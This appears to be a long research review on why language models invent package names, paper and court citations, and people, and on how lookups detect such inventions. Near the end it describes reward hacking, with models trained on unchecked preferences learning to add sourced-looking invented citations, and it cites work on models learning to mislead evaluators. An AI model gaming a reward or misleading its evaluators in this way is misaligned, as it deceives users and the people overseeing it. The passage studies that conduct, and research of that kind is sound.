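An analysis on Social Science Space found that fabricated citations were the most common type of court incident up to December 2025, followed by types including misrepresented precedents and false quotations. This does not refute the harder-errors view, because opposing lawyers are more likely to notice a missing case than a misread one. In *Noland*, a California appeal, the judges compared the citations with the cases. The law firm Proskauer (2025) reports that 21 of 23 citations had quotations or topics that did not appear in the cited cases, but only some of the cases did not exist.

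A false quotation is an invented thing because it implies that a specific string of words appears in a specific document. A program that has the document can search for those words. Similarly, a program can catch an invented function in a real package only if it looks up the function rather than just the package. A program can therefore catch more inventions if the list it checks is more detailed.

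There is usually no complete list of what a person has said. Willison quotes a correction from *The Times*, which had printed a remark attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. The remark was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation. Poilievre exists, and the summary may have been fair, but he never said those words. OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026) describes the same fault in *The Future of Truth* by Steven Rosenbaum, who had used ChatGPT and Claude.

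The category is clearly defined only where a complete list exists and the claim is that an exact string is on it. Package names meet that condition, and so do the functions in a given version of a library and quotations from an opinion whose text is available. References to papers do not, because they have several parts and there is no agreed rule for how many must match. A training reward based on package names can therefore target invented packages precisely while doing nothing about cases like `tabula`. To reward real references, a trainer first has to decide whether a reference like the MuSR one counts as real.

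Separating invented names from other errors can be useful even when the boundary is imprecise. Rao and colleagues distinguish stale links, which once worked, from dead links that apparently never existed. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, but none of those from four of OpenAI's search models were. A single rate of broken links would have hidden this difference, which matters because stale links need a fresher search index, while invented links need a change in how the model produces addresses.

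Looking up a source can't reveal a misgrounded citation, but software can label some of them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, collected 1,453 citations, about a third of them correct and the rest wrong in one of nine ways. They gave eight recent models the citing sentence and the relevant passage from the source. When the models reasoned before answering, they separated correct citations from incorrect ones with an average macro-F1 score of about 95 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best model scored 60 at naming the kind of mistake.

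This weakens the claim that only invented names can be labeled without human judgement, though the test was easier than real checking. The researchers had already found the right passage, and people had made most of the wrong citations by altering correct ones. Some examples were real, though. One paper reported that studies using focus groups had run anywhere from 1 to 96 of them, often without explaining the number, and another paper cited it as recommending three. The same team that wrote the first paper later checked 205 articles that had cited it and found that about half had mistaken its description of common practice for advice.

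## How reliably a lookup settles whether something exists

Training a model on invented names and checking what it writes both require labeling every name as real or invented. A lookup can mislabel a real thing as invented (a false alarm) or an invented thing as real (a false pass). Package registries give a clear answer about almost any name. Indexes of papers, databases of court opinions and lists of people are progressively less reliable. Two researchers have nevertheless had to correct published rates, one for packages and one for papers, mainly because a program had extracted the wrong strings from a text before looking them up.

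### Package names in 2024

In *We Have a Package for You!*, the first large study of package hallucinations, Spracklen and colleagues tested three of OpenAI's GPT models and 13 open models. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model wrote the other half by turning the official descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks. The 16 tested models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

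Finding the package names in this code was harder than looking them up. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, and import statements do not reliably give package names. The researchers therefore showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed. They also gave the model the original task again and asked which packages would help with it. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024.

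By this measure, 440,445 of 2.23 million names were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% on the Python prompts. Lanyado's earlier tests found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, whereas Spracklen and colleagues found 5.76% and 4.05%. Most of that gap presumably comes from which questions each study asked and how it collected names, so a single rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

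The researchers took 500 Python prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Many inventions are therefore stable responses to a particular question, while others are one-offs. Models mostly invented different names, with 81% of the distinct names appearing in only one model's output.

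The lists could have caused errors in both directions. If someone had already registered an invented name, the lookup would have counted it as real, so Spracklen and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. A package deleted from PyPI would have counted as invented, but only 133 of the 76,489 invented Python names belonged to deleted packages. Checking the wrong registry would have caused many more errors, since 6,705 of those names were real JavaScript packages.

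### Five models in 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
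| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

These rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, no longer does worse than the closed ones. The 2024 models invented more names in JavaScript, but the other language now has the higher rate.

Although the studies share prompts, their rates are only roughly comparable across years. Spracklen and colleagues got many of their names by asking models for lists of packages, but Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements. A model may invent names at a different rate when it writes a list than when it writes a program. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates. The results are good evidence that models still invent a few percent of package names, but weaker evidence that the rate has not changed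 since 2024.

Churilov had earlier published higher figures, and correcting them lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The earlier count had three main problems. Its package lists dated from 2025, so a package published between then and April 2026 looked invented even though it existed when the model named it. It treated the names in import statements as package names, although the two can differ, as with `import yaml`. It also included strings that no registry would accept as package names, such as those containing a space or a line break.

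Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how much each problem contributed:

| Correction for Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Invented names in the earlier count | 1,394 |
| Import names of real packages | −189 |
| Packages that already existed when the model named them | −51 |
| Names that no registry accepts | −44 |
| Names whose status stayed unclear | −11 |
| Spelling variant of an existing package | −1 |
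| Invented names in the corrected count | 1,098 |

Import names account for almost two thirds of the 296 mentions removed. The model mentioned roughly 30,200 packages in total, so the correction lowers its rate of invented packages from about 4.6% to 3.63%.

The new check worked in four steps:

1. Churilov removed stray bits of code, impossible names and import names that a public table links to a real package. A name stayed in if it appeared even once in an install command, because that command fetches whatever is registered under the exact name.
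2. A program looked up each remaining name on the live registries, using two separate services for PyPI and two for npm.
3. It repeated the lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if both services reported it absent both times.
4. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time at which the model had written the name.

The earlier versions had flagged 3,445 distinct names, and the first step removed 981. Of the 2,464 looked up in the live registries, 2,257 were absent, 161 belonged to packages that were already registered when the model named them, and 25 belonged to packages published afterwards. The other 21, less than 1%, remained unclear. The live registries were therefore a very good source of labels. Most of the earlier error came from looking up the wrong strings, and much of the rest from using an old copy of the lists.

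A few names can cause many errors of this kind. Across the five models, 54 import names caused 906 of the false alarms, because the models used them repeatedly in working code. These names also distorted the list of names that all five models supposedly invented. Of the 121 Python names on that list, 26 came only from correct import statements, and all five models produced them because they were correct. Training on the uncorrected labels would have penalised all five models for correct code.

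Some errors remain because the public table covers only about 1,157 import names, so rarer ones are still counted as invented, and because the program missed less common ways of installing packages. The labels also go out of date, since someone had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. A successful lookup also doesn't show that a package is usable. When npm removes malware, it can leave an empty placeholder under the same name, and the models suggested 13 such names.

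### Papers

İlter had to make a much larger correction. The January 2026 version of the study of 50 survey papers reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced. The November version found that 0.14% were fabricated, the 13 references described earlier. The first version had read the citations from PDF files, where spaces are easily lost, and its search pattern for DOIs included text that came after valid ones. The resulting identifiers did not resolve. İlter could match 731 of the 939 supposedly untraceable citations to entries in the papers' source files, and none of those was a fabrication. The first version had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications.

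Reading the source files solved the extraction problem, but the lookup was still unreliable. İlter's program searched by identifier and title, and put 49 references into the two categories meant to catch fabrications. Only five of them were fabricated, so about nine in ten were flagged wrongly. The program missed the other eight fabrications, more than half the total, because their titles were close enough to real ones to count as partial matches. These numbers are small, and they describe the lookup before İlter settled the doubtful cases by hand with help from Claude. Those cases included 19 real scholarly works missing from every index the program had searched, and 79 blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar items.

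Citations straight from a model are a harder test for a lookup than references in published papers, most of which are real. Naboulsi used software to check 40,840 model citations for a study of how post-training affects invented sources. The software searched four scholarly databases and CourtListener. It labeled 21.7% of the citations real and 42.9% fabricated, and could not verify the remaining 35.4%.

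Naboulsi also hand-labeled 50 citations from a pilot run without seeing the software's verdicts, and the software agreed with only 46% of these labels. Since 44 of the 50 citations were real, at least 21 of the software's 27 mistakes were failures to confirm a real work. A reward based on the software's verdicts would have penalized a model for many correct citations and given no clear signal on a third of its output.

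Naboulsi then had a language model with web search re-examine every citation that the databases had not confirmed. Agreement on the same 50 citations rose to 96%, though calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a second sample of 150, chosen to include more fabrications, accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. The combined system caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed, only 12 turned out to be real. One person did all the labeling, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed.

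Unlike a registry, the searching model also changed its standard of judgement partway through the run. On questions about well-known works, the share of citations it called real fell from 66% to 55%, although the mix of citations had barely changed. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five publicly available checking tools on documents known to contain invented citations. The tools often gave useful warnings, but their results were inconsistent, and all five were limited by misread references, incomplete records and gaps in the databases.

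#### Counting without judging each reference

Zhao and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by not deciding which individual references were invented. They took 111 million references from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which left 4.9% of the references without a match. Removing references to non-academic works lowered that share to 2.33%, and cleaning up the titles and searching again lowered it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

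A search like this always fails to match some real references. The researchers measured how many by looking at papers from before language models were in wide use. The unmatched share stayed fairly level until late 2022 and then rose, and they attribute only the rise to hallucination. If 15 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2021 and 19 had none in 2025, the method would attribute four of the 19 to language models, without identifying which four.

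By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend held until December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

The method assumes that ordinary matching failures stayed as common as before. If researchers had started citing more works that the indexes don't cover, it would count those as hallucinations. Two findings make this unlikely to explain all of the excess. Unmatched references were more common in fields where the writing showed more signs of AI use, with a correlation of 0.44, and authors named in the excess references were 22% less likely to match the profile of any published researcher.

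The estimate may also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, even without a record of the work itself. An invented reference could therefore pass if several authors had copied it from each other. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar entries with citations but no traceable publication have multiplied since 2024. The indexes are slowly filling with the errors that people use them to detect, and human review does little to stop this. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the hallucinated references survived into the published version.

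An estimate of this kind is useful for tracking the problem over time, but it cannot be used to label training data or identify which reference an editor should query.

#### Flagging individual references

Topaz and colleagues judged individual references in a letter that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the fullest account. The team's software compared each reference in 2.5 million PubMed Central papers with the record that its identifier pointed to. When the two did not match, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the title. Retraction Watch adds that the team used AI to separate fabrications from differences in formatting, such as a shortened title. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four databases contained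 it, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong.

Of 97.1 million references checked, the system flagged 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one flagged reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 for papers published in 2026 up to mid-February. The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references would be real works. Practical Neurology points out that the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught.

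Topaz's group may well have missed a large share of the fabricated references. At the end of 2025, it was finding 51.3 per 10,000 papers in PubMed Central. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 13 in every 100,000 references. Zhao and colleagues, who also studied PubMed Central, estimated 270 in every 100,000 for August 2025, about twenty times as many.

One likely reason is that Topaz's group left out references without a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could be counted only if it carried a made-up identifier or another paper's. Part of the gap may also come from real works among the excess that Zhao and colleagues measured. Because the two methods are prone to different errors, the steep rise in invented references that both teams found is more trustworthy than either team's estimate of their number.

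### Court opinions

Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, said in 2023 that the database held more than 99.9% of the precedential case law published in the United States. This figure covers opinions that courts publish as precedents for later cases, which printed reporters collect. It excludes the many unreported opinions, which mainly settle the dispute at hand but are sometimes cited by lawyers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson write in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that many opinions are available only on the paid services Westlaw and Lexis, and some are not even there. LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?* also noted gaps in coverage of the law of Native American tribes, which the paid services cover poorly too.

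How much a failed search proves therefore depends on the form of the citation. The citation for *Varghese* placed it in the *Federal Reporter*, which prints precedential opinions, so its absence from a nearly complete collection of such opinions would have been strong evidence that the case did not exist. Schwartz's guess that the case might be unpublished did not fit that citation. The same guess is reasonable when a citation gives only a docket number or a Westlaw number, and a failed search on CourtListener may then mean only that the opinion is unreported.

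Checking whether a case exists can be hard without a database subscription. *Who Checks the Citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), describes a Pennsylvania lawsuit in which a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the number 2019 WL 1396975. On Westlaw, that number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision by a federal court in New York. People who represent themselves in court usually have no access to Westlaw. In Canada, the free database CanLII holds most court opinions, so a failed search there gives an ordinary litigant better evidence that a case does not exist.

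Since 2024, CourtListener has offered a tool that automates the search. According to Free Law Project (2024), a user can submit about fifty pages of text, and the tool extracts the citations, matches them to opinions and flags any that are invalid or ambiguous. At launch, it had almost ten million citations to match against.

Because CourtListener's coverage has gaps, Naboulsi counted legal citations it could not match as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Otherwise, obscure but real federal opinions would have counted as inventions. Naboulsi also left state courts out of the questions, since CourtListener's coverage of their unreported decisions is incomplete. This avoids many false alarms but leaves some invented cases unlabelled. The model with web search was not a good substitute because it had no access to CourtListener, and a web search can confirm that a case with a given name exists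 without showing that the volume and page are right.

Researchers who search both CourtListener and Westlaw can settle whether a cited case exists more often than those who search only one. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it led to no real case or if the name and the reporter reference belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to check.

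The researchers then planted errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022, to test whether AI could find them. GPT-5, with search tools, found all of the nonexistent citations and 97% of those whose case name and reference did not match. This overstates how well it would do on real filings, because the team made the nonexistent citations by inserting implausible volumes, reporters or page numbers, whereas models usually invent more plausible ones. GPT-5 was much worse at noticing that a citation pointed to the wrong page of the right case, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

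Human errors can also look like invented cases. The AI checker found that one of the old briefs placed *Vela v. City of Houston* in volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter* instead of volume 276. A lookup would rightly reject that citation, but the case exists. A checker also has to search by name before concluding that someone invented a case.

### People

There is no general registry of people, only lists of those who have held a certain role. Courts keep rosters of judges and records of the parties to lawsuits, professional bodies list licensed lawyers and doctors, and scholarly indexes profile published authors. If a name is missing from one of these lists, that shows, at most, that nobody held that role under that name. The clerk found no party called Varghese, which was enough to discredit the supposed appeal but did not show that no such passenger existed.

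Even within a role, failing to find a name is weak evidence that the person doesn't exist. People publish under initials, change their names or spell them differently in another alphabet, and a new researcher may have no profile yet. Zhao and colleagues found fewer matching profiles for the authors in hallucinated references, but this difference between large groups would not justify calling any one author invented.

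Finding an author's name also does little to prove that a citation is real. One of the survey papers that İlter examined credits Scideator and Virtual Scientists, two real research systems, to the author pairs "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" and "Johnson, Peter; Davis, Emily". İlter describes these names as generic, and none of the four people wrote the work credited to them. The George Smith cited here is invented, but a search for the name would find many real people. Models also credit real people with papers they never wrote. CIDRAP reports that 60% of the 30 references checked in a 2025 surgical paper in a cancer journal were fabricated, and that the fabricated references listed real urologists as authors.

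A better check is to find the work and compare its authors with those in the reference, but this depends on finding the right work. When İlter's program compared authors, it flagged only two of the nine references that combined parts of real publications.

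## Whether models invent names because they lack knowledge

Looking up a name can show that it is invented, but not why the model produced it. The simplest explanation is that the model never learned the right name, so it guessed. This fits many invented names, especially those of obscure works. It is less convincing for things that the training text mentions often. Some models also answer even when their internal states contain signs that they should not.

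### Why imitating text produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a base model can be expected to make errors even if all its training text is true. They start their argument with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which is easier than writing.

Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then make a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. Count its verdict as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. The theorem is:

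err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it judges valid and their share of the training text.

To see why this holds, suppose the model accepts a tenth of all the errors as valid. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability is above one tenth, and the model writes one of them at least that often. If it instead rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, a calibrated model gives about a tenth of its own probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, which is very little when errors far outnumber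 them, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake affects only half of the test.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training favors that adjustment.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not seen. Birthdays are the standard example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. For facts of this kind they prove a more specific bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

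err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- **N** is the number of training examples.
- **sr**, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N.
- **m** is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question.
- **δ** is miscalibration, as before, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the training text states a birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. The bound is then:

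err ≥ 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.180 − δ

A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, here below about 20.1%, so the 18% bound is close to the best possible. With only 100,000 birthdays and the same singleton rate, the third term would be larger than 0.2 and the bound would not rule out any error rate.

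Alan Turing found that the share of observations that are singletons, meaning they have occurred exactly once, is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in the text are singletons, about a fifth of further mentions would be of people whose birthdays are not in the text. A model that imitates the text states birthdays for these people as often as further text would, but it has no basis for choosing the dates.

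The bound does not make errors inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would make none, though it would be a badly calibrated model of ordinary text. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, and Kalai and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to scoring rules that reward guessing.

### Well-known and obscure works

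*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of the bound and noted that it does not explain invented references to books and articles. People publish to be noticed, and even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Apart from very recent papers, few therefore appear only once in a large collection of web text, so the bound does not force a model to invent titles.

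They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. A model has to store many kinds of information in its weights, and may not retain a title even after seeing it several times in training. It would then lack the knowledge even though its training text contained it. This would also explain why consulting a database can help even when the database contains only information from the training text.

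For a famous paper or a landmark ruling, then, the singleton bound is close to zero, and an invented citation needs another explanation. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for obscure works. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and two named the wrong university. Many unreported court opinions are presumably even closer to the birthday case, since they may hardly appear in training text.

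The request matters too, because ignorance forces a model to choose between inventing and declining only when the request is narrow. A model asked for a paper on a broad topic could name a famous one, but a question about a birthday has only one right answer. Steven Schwartz's request was narrow, because he wanted rulings that bankruptcy pauses a treaty's time limit. Sometimes no true answer exists, as in Kalai and Vempala's example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named".

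The bound also can't predict the rates that researchers measure with registries. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is a statement that the source of the training text could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. By that standard, a lucky guess at a real package that the source never mentions is an error, but a registry lookup would count it as correct.

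### Package names follow patterns

Package names are partly arbitrary, so nobody could deduce that Python's YAML library is registered as PyYAML. But many names follow conventions, such as joining a tool's name to a language's name, and a model can use a convention to name a package that nobody has written. Kalai and Vempala contrast made-up book titles with statements such as 17 < 124398, which may never have appeared in print but follow from a rule. A conventional package name can also seem to follow from a rule, but the package exists only if someone has registered it.

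Some invented package names vary from one attempt to the next, as we would expect if models were guessing them the way they guess birthdays. But Spracklen and colleagues found that many prompts produced the same invented name every time, and that thousands of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages. Those errors look more like misapplied knowledge. They also cast doubt on an assumption behind Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true, because a name that follows a common convention is presumably more likely to exist than a random string.

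In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 tasks in the programming language Rust to models from six families and looked for invented crates, as Rust's packages are called. They found four recurring patterns, which they interpret as structured confusions. For example, a model may treat part of Rust's standard library as a separate crate, so the name is real but the model is wrong about what kind of thing it refers to. This is an easy mistake because programs refer to both in a similar way.

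Rates of invention were similar across model families and sizes. If limited capacity were the main cause, larger models should invent fewer names, because they can store more. The singleton bound does not depend on model size, so this result is compatible with it. Zheng and colleagues also found that adding retrieved information to the prompt did not effectively reduce invented crates. Retrieval should have helped if the models lacked only the real names, unless it fetched the wrong information.

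### Internal signs that a name is familiar

A model that lacks a fact could avoid guessing if it could detect the gap. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of such gaps inside two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the names in between.

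They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state at each token into thousands of components called latents. Some latents were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of entity. In the smaller Gemma model, one latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The unknown-name latents were also active more often on titles of songs released after the models' training.

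The researchers then altered the latents while the chat version of the model answered questions, a technique called steering. Strengthening the unknown-name latent made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing the latent's direction from the model's weights made the model decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name latent made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. It also increased attention to the name in later parts of the model, which is part of how a model retrieves facts about a name. Effects on refusal were similar but weaker in the other two models.

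In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that lead it to decline to answer appeared to be active by default in conversations, and components that activate on familiar names suppressed them. The model declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays. When the researchers strengthened the familiar-name components, it named a sport, apparently at random.

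The same researchers studied a case in which the model was asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. The familiar-name components were weakly active, and suppressing them made the model decline to answer. The model seems to have recognised his name and answered without knowing which papers he wrote. Because the paper was real, checking that the title existed would not have caught the error, but the same failure could presumably produce an invented title. The researchers cautioned that they had found only part of the mechanism, because they had to alter the components far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects.

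### Does the model use the signal?

Later work confirms that the signal exists but casts doubt on whether these latents control the decision to answer. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced both the separation of known from unknown names in the smaller Gemma model and the strong effect of steering. But setting the unknown-name latent to a value near the top of its natural range had little effect on the model's behaviour.

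| Change to the unknown-name latent | Change in abstention on unknown names |
|---|---|
| Original steering, from the name to the end of the prompt | +46 points (33% to 79%) |
| Value far above the natural range, at the name only | +12 points |
| Value near the top of the natural range, at the name only | +1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2) |

They also matched 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown names. Copying the unknown-name latent's value from an unknown name to its known partner reproduced only 12% of that difference, and doing the same with the known-name latent reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. A similar edit to a component for refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 percentage points, so their method could detect an effect.

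In another of their tests, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used an entity's common name instead of a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of "BFP4F". Copying the whole internal state at the end of the common name into the question with the alias recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-name latent, the single latent that best indicates recognition, recovered none of it. Recognition therefore affects the answer, but the relevant information seems to lie elsewhere in the model's state.

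Other studies give reason to doubt that models have a dedicated internal signal for invention. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke down the internal difference between refusals and wrong answers and found features of tone, such as hedging, politeness and apology, but none that marks an invented answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. In those states, a false answer based on a strong association looks much like correct recall. The Karpathy error fits this description, and a package name blended from two real ones may too. If so, checking the model's internal state would miss some of the most plausible inventions.

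A familiarity check can also exclude real names. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which studies a Polish model, warns that abstaining on unfamiliar names affects little-known entities more. A model using this rule would avoid inventing obscure packages and authors partly by refusing to mention real ones.

A model may answer even when there is some sign of ignorance. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model wrote anything, they took its score for the most likely opening of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "I don't know". The difference was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Earlier parts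 of the models raised the difference and later parts lowered it, often by too little to favour abstaining.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control and not of knowledge. That is too strong a claim about all of the 27%, because the signal was imperfect and may have been missing in some of those cases. But a small classifier that read the relevant parts of each model chose between answering and abstaining 12.2 points more accurately than the model's own scores did, so the models were failing to use some of the information they had. None of the benchmarks asked for packages or papers. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) covers a closer case and reports that some models often decline when asked about little-known names, while others always write a confident biography. Whether a model invents something therefore depends on more than whether it knows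 the name.

### A blurred boundary between real and invented packages

In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that package hallucination is not simply due to a lack of knowledge. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for Python packages that work with tools from ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre. It listed real packages, including `cffi` and `iris`, alongside invented ones. They think the model has learned many valid packages but does not clearly separate them from plausible false names for the task at hand.

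The example alone does not rule out ignorance, because a model can know `cffi` without knowing which packages handle ECMWF data. Their editing experiment is better evidence. They located the parts of three models that most affected the preference for invented over real names, and trained small additions to those parts. The training made real packages from each model's earlier answers more likely and invented ones less likely, so it supplied no new package names. Yet the share of invented packages fell by 65.4% on prompts not used in the editing.

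Some of this gain may come from suppressing particular false names that recur across prompts. The same edit also had a much smaller effect on other tasks, reducing invented packages by 34.0% when the models recommended install commands and by only 12.8% when they wrote code. If the edit had fully repaired the models' general ability to tell which packages exist, the improvement should have carried over better to these tasks.

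The boundary explanation is compatible with the statistical one. The Is-It-Valid test measures how well a model separates valid statements from errors, which is what Liu and colleagues mean by a boundary. Kalai and colleagues describe two possible causes of a bad boundary. The training data may contain no pattern that determines the answer, as with birthdays, or the model may fit an existing pattern poorly. They illustrate the second cause with DeepSeek-V3, which repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" even though the user had supplied the word and no fact was missing. A related model that reasons step by step counted them correctly.

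### How invented names differ from other factual errors

Invented names and other factual errors seem to have the same causes in different proportions. A wrong birthday is close to a pure guess, while an invented dissertation title is a guess guided by what the model has learned about the author's field. Invented packages come more from patterns, because naming conventions make many false names plausible. In each case the model also fails to abstain. The research on recognising names tested people, films, songs and cities, so applying it to packages is an inference.

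These proportions affect what training can achieve. If the training text never contained a fact, rewarding the model for correct names can teach it to decline, but only an outside source can supply the answer. If the model has learned enough to separate real names from false ones but does so badly, training can improve its answers without adding any facts, as editing did for packages. Any benefit to honesty in general depends on teaching the model to abstain, because failure to abstain is the part of the cause that invented names most clearly share with other errors. Learning that part of Rust's standard library is not a separate crate, for example, would not help a model admit that it doesn't know someone's birthday.

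## Whether post-training teaches models to invent sources

Models often name a source even when they don't know one and could decline to. One possible explanation is post-training, which could teach models to invent sources if it rewards answers for looking well sourced. Naboulsi designed the study of 40,840 model citations to test this explanation.

### The reward-hacking explanation

In preference optimisation, citations tend to make an answer look better supported, and a judge who doesn't look them up will reward an invented one as much as a real one. Looking them up is expensive, and Naboulsi argues that most training pipelines skip it. Invention would then be reward hacking, since the model would score well for answers that look sourced while its actual sourcing got worse. A larger model would not necessarily invent less, because its training would still reward invented citations.

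Ignorance is the simpler explanation. The singleton bound predicts some errors in base models, before any reward is involved, but it does not predict that post-training makes invention more common. The closest precedent Naboulsi cites is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators without being trained to. Reward hacking does not require an intention to deceive, and Naboulsi does not claim that the models had one.

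### Questions, models and prompts

Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis plan in May 2026, before collecting any of the answers. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine, with 100 questions of each of these types in each field:

- **Well known:** the right source exists and many others cite it. Half of the academic questions concern papers with more than 9,999 citations.
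- **Obscure but real:** the right source exists, but only 2 to 49 others cite it.
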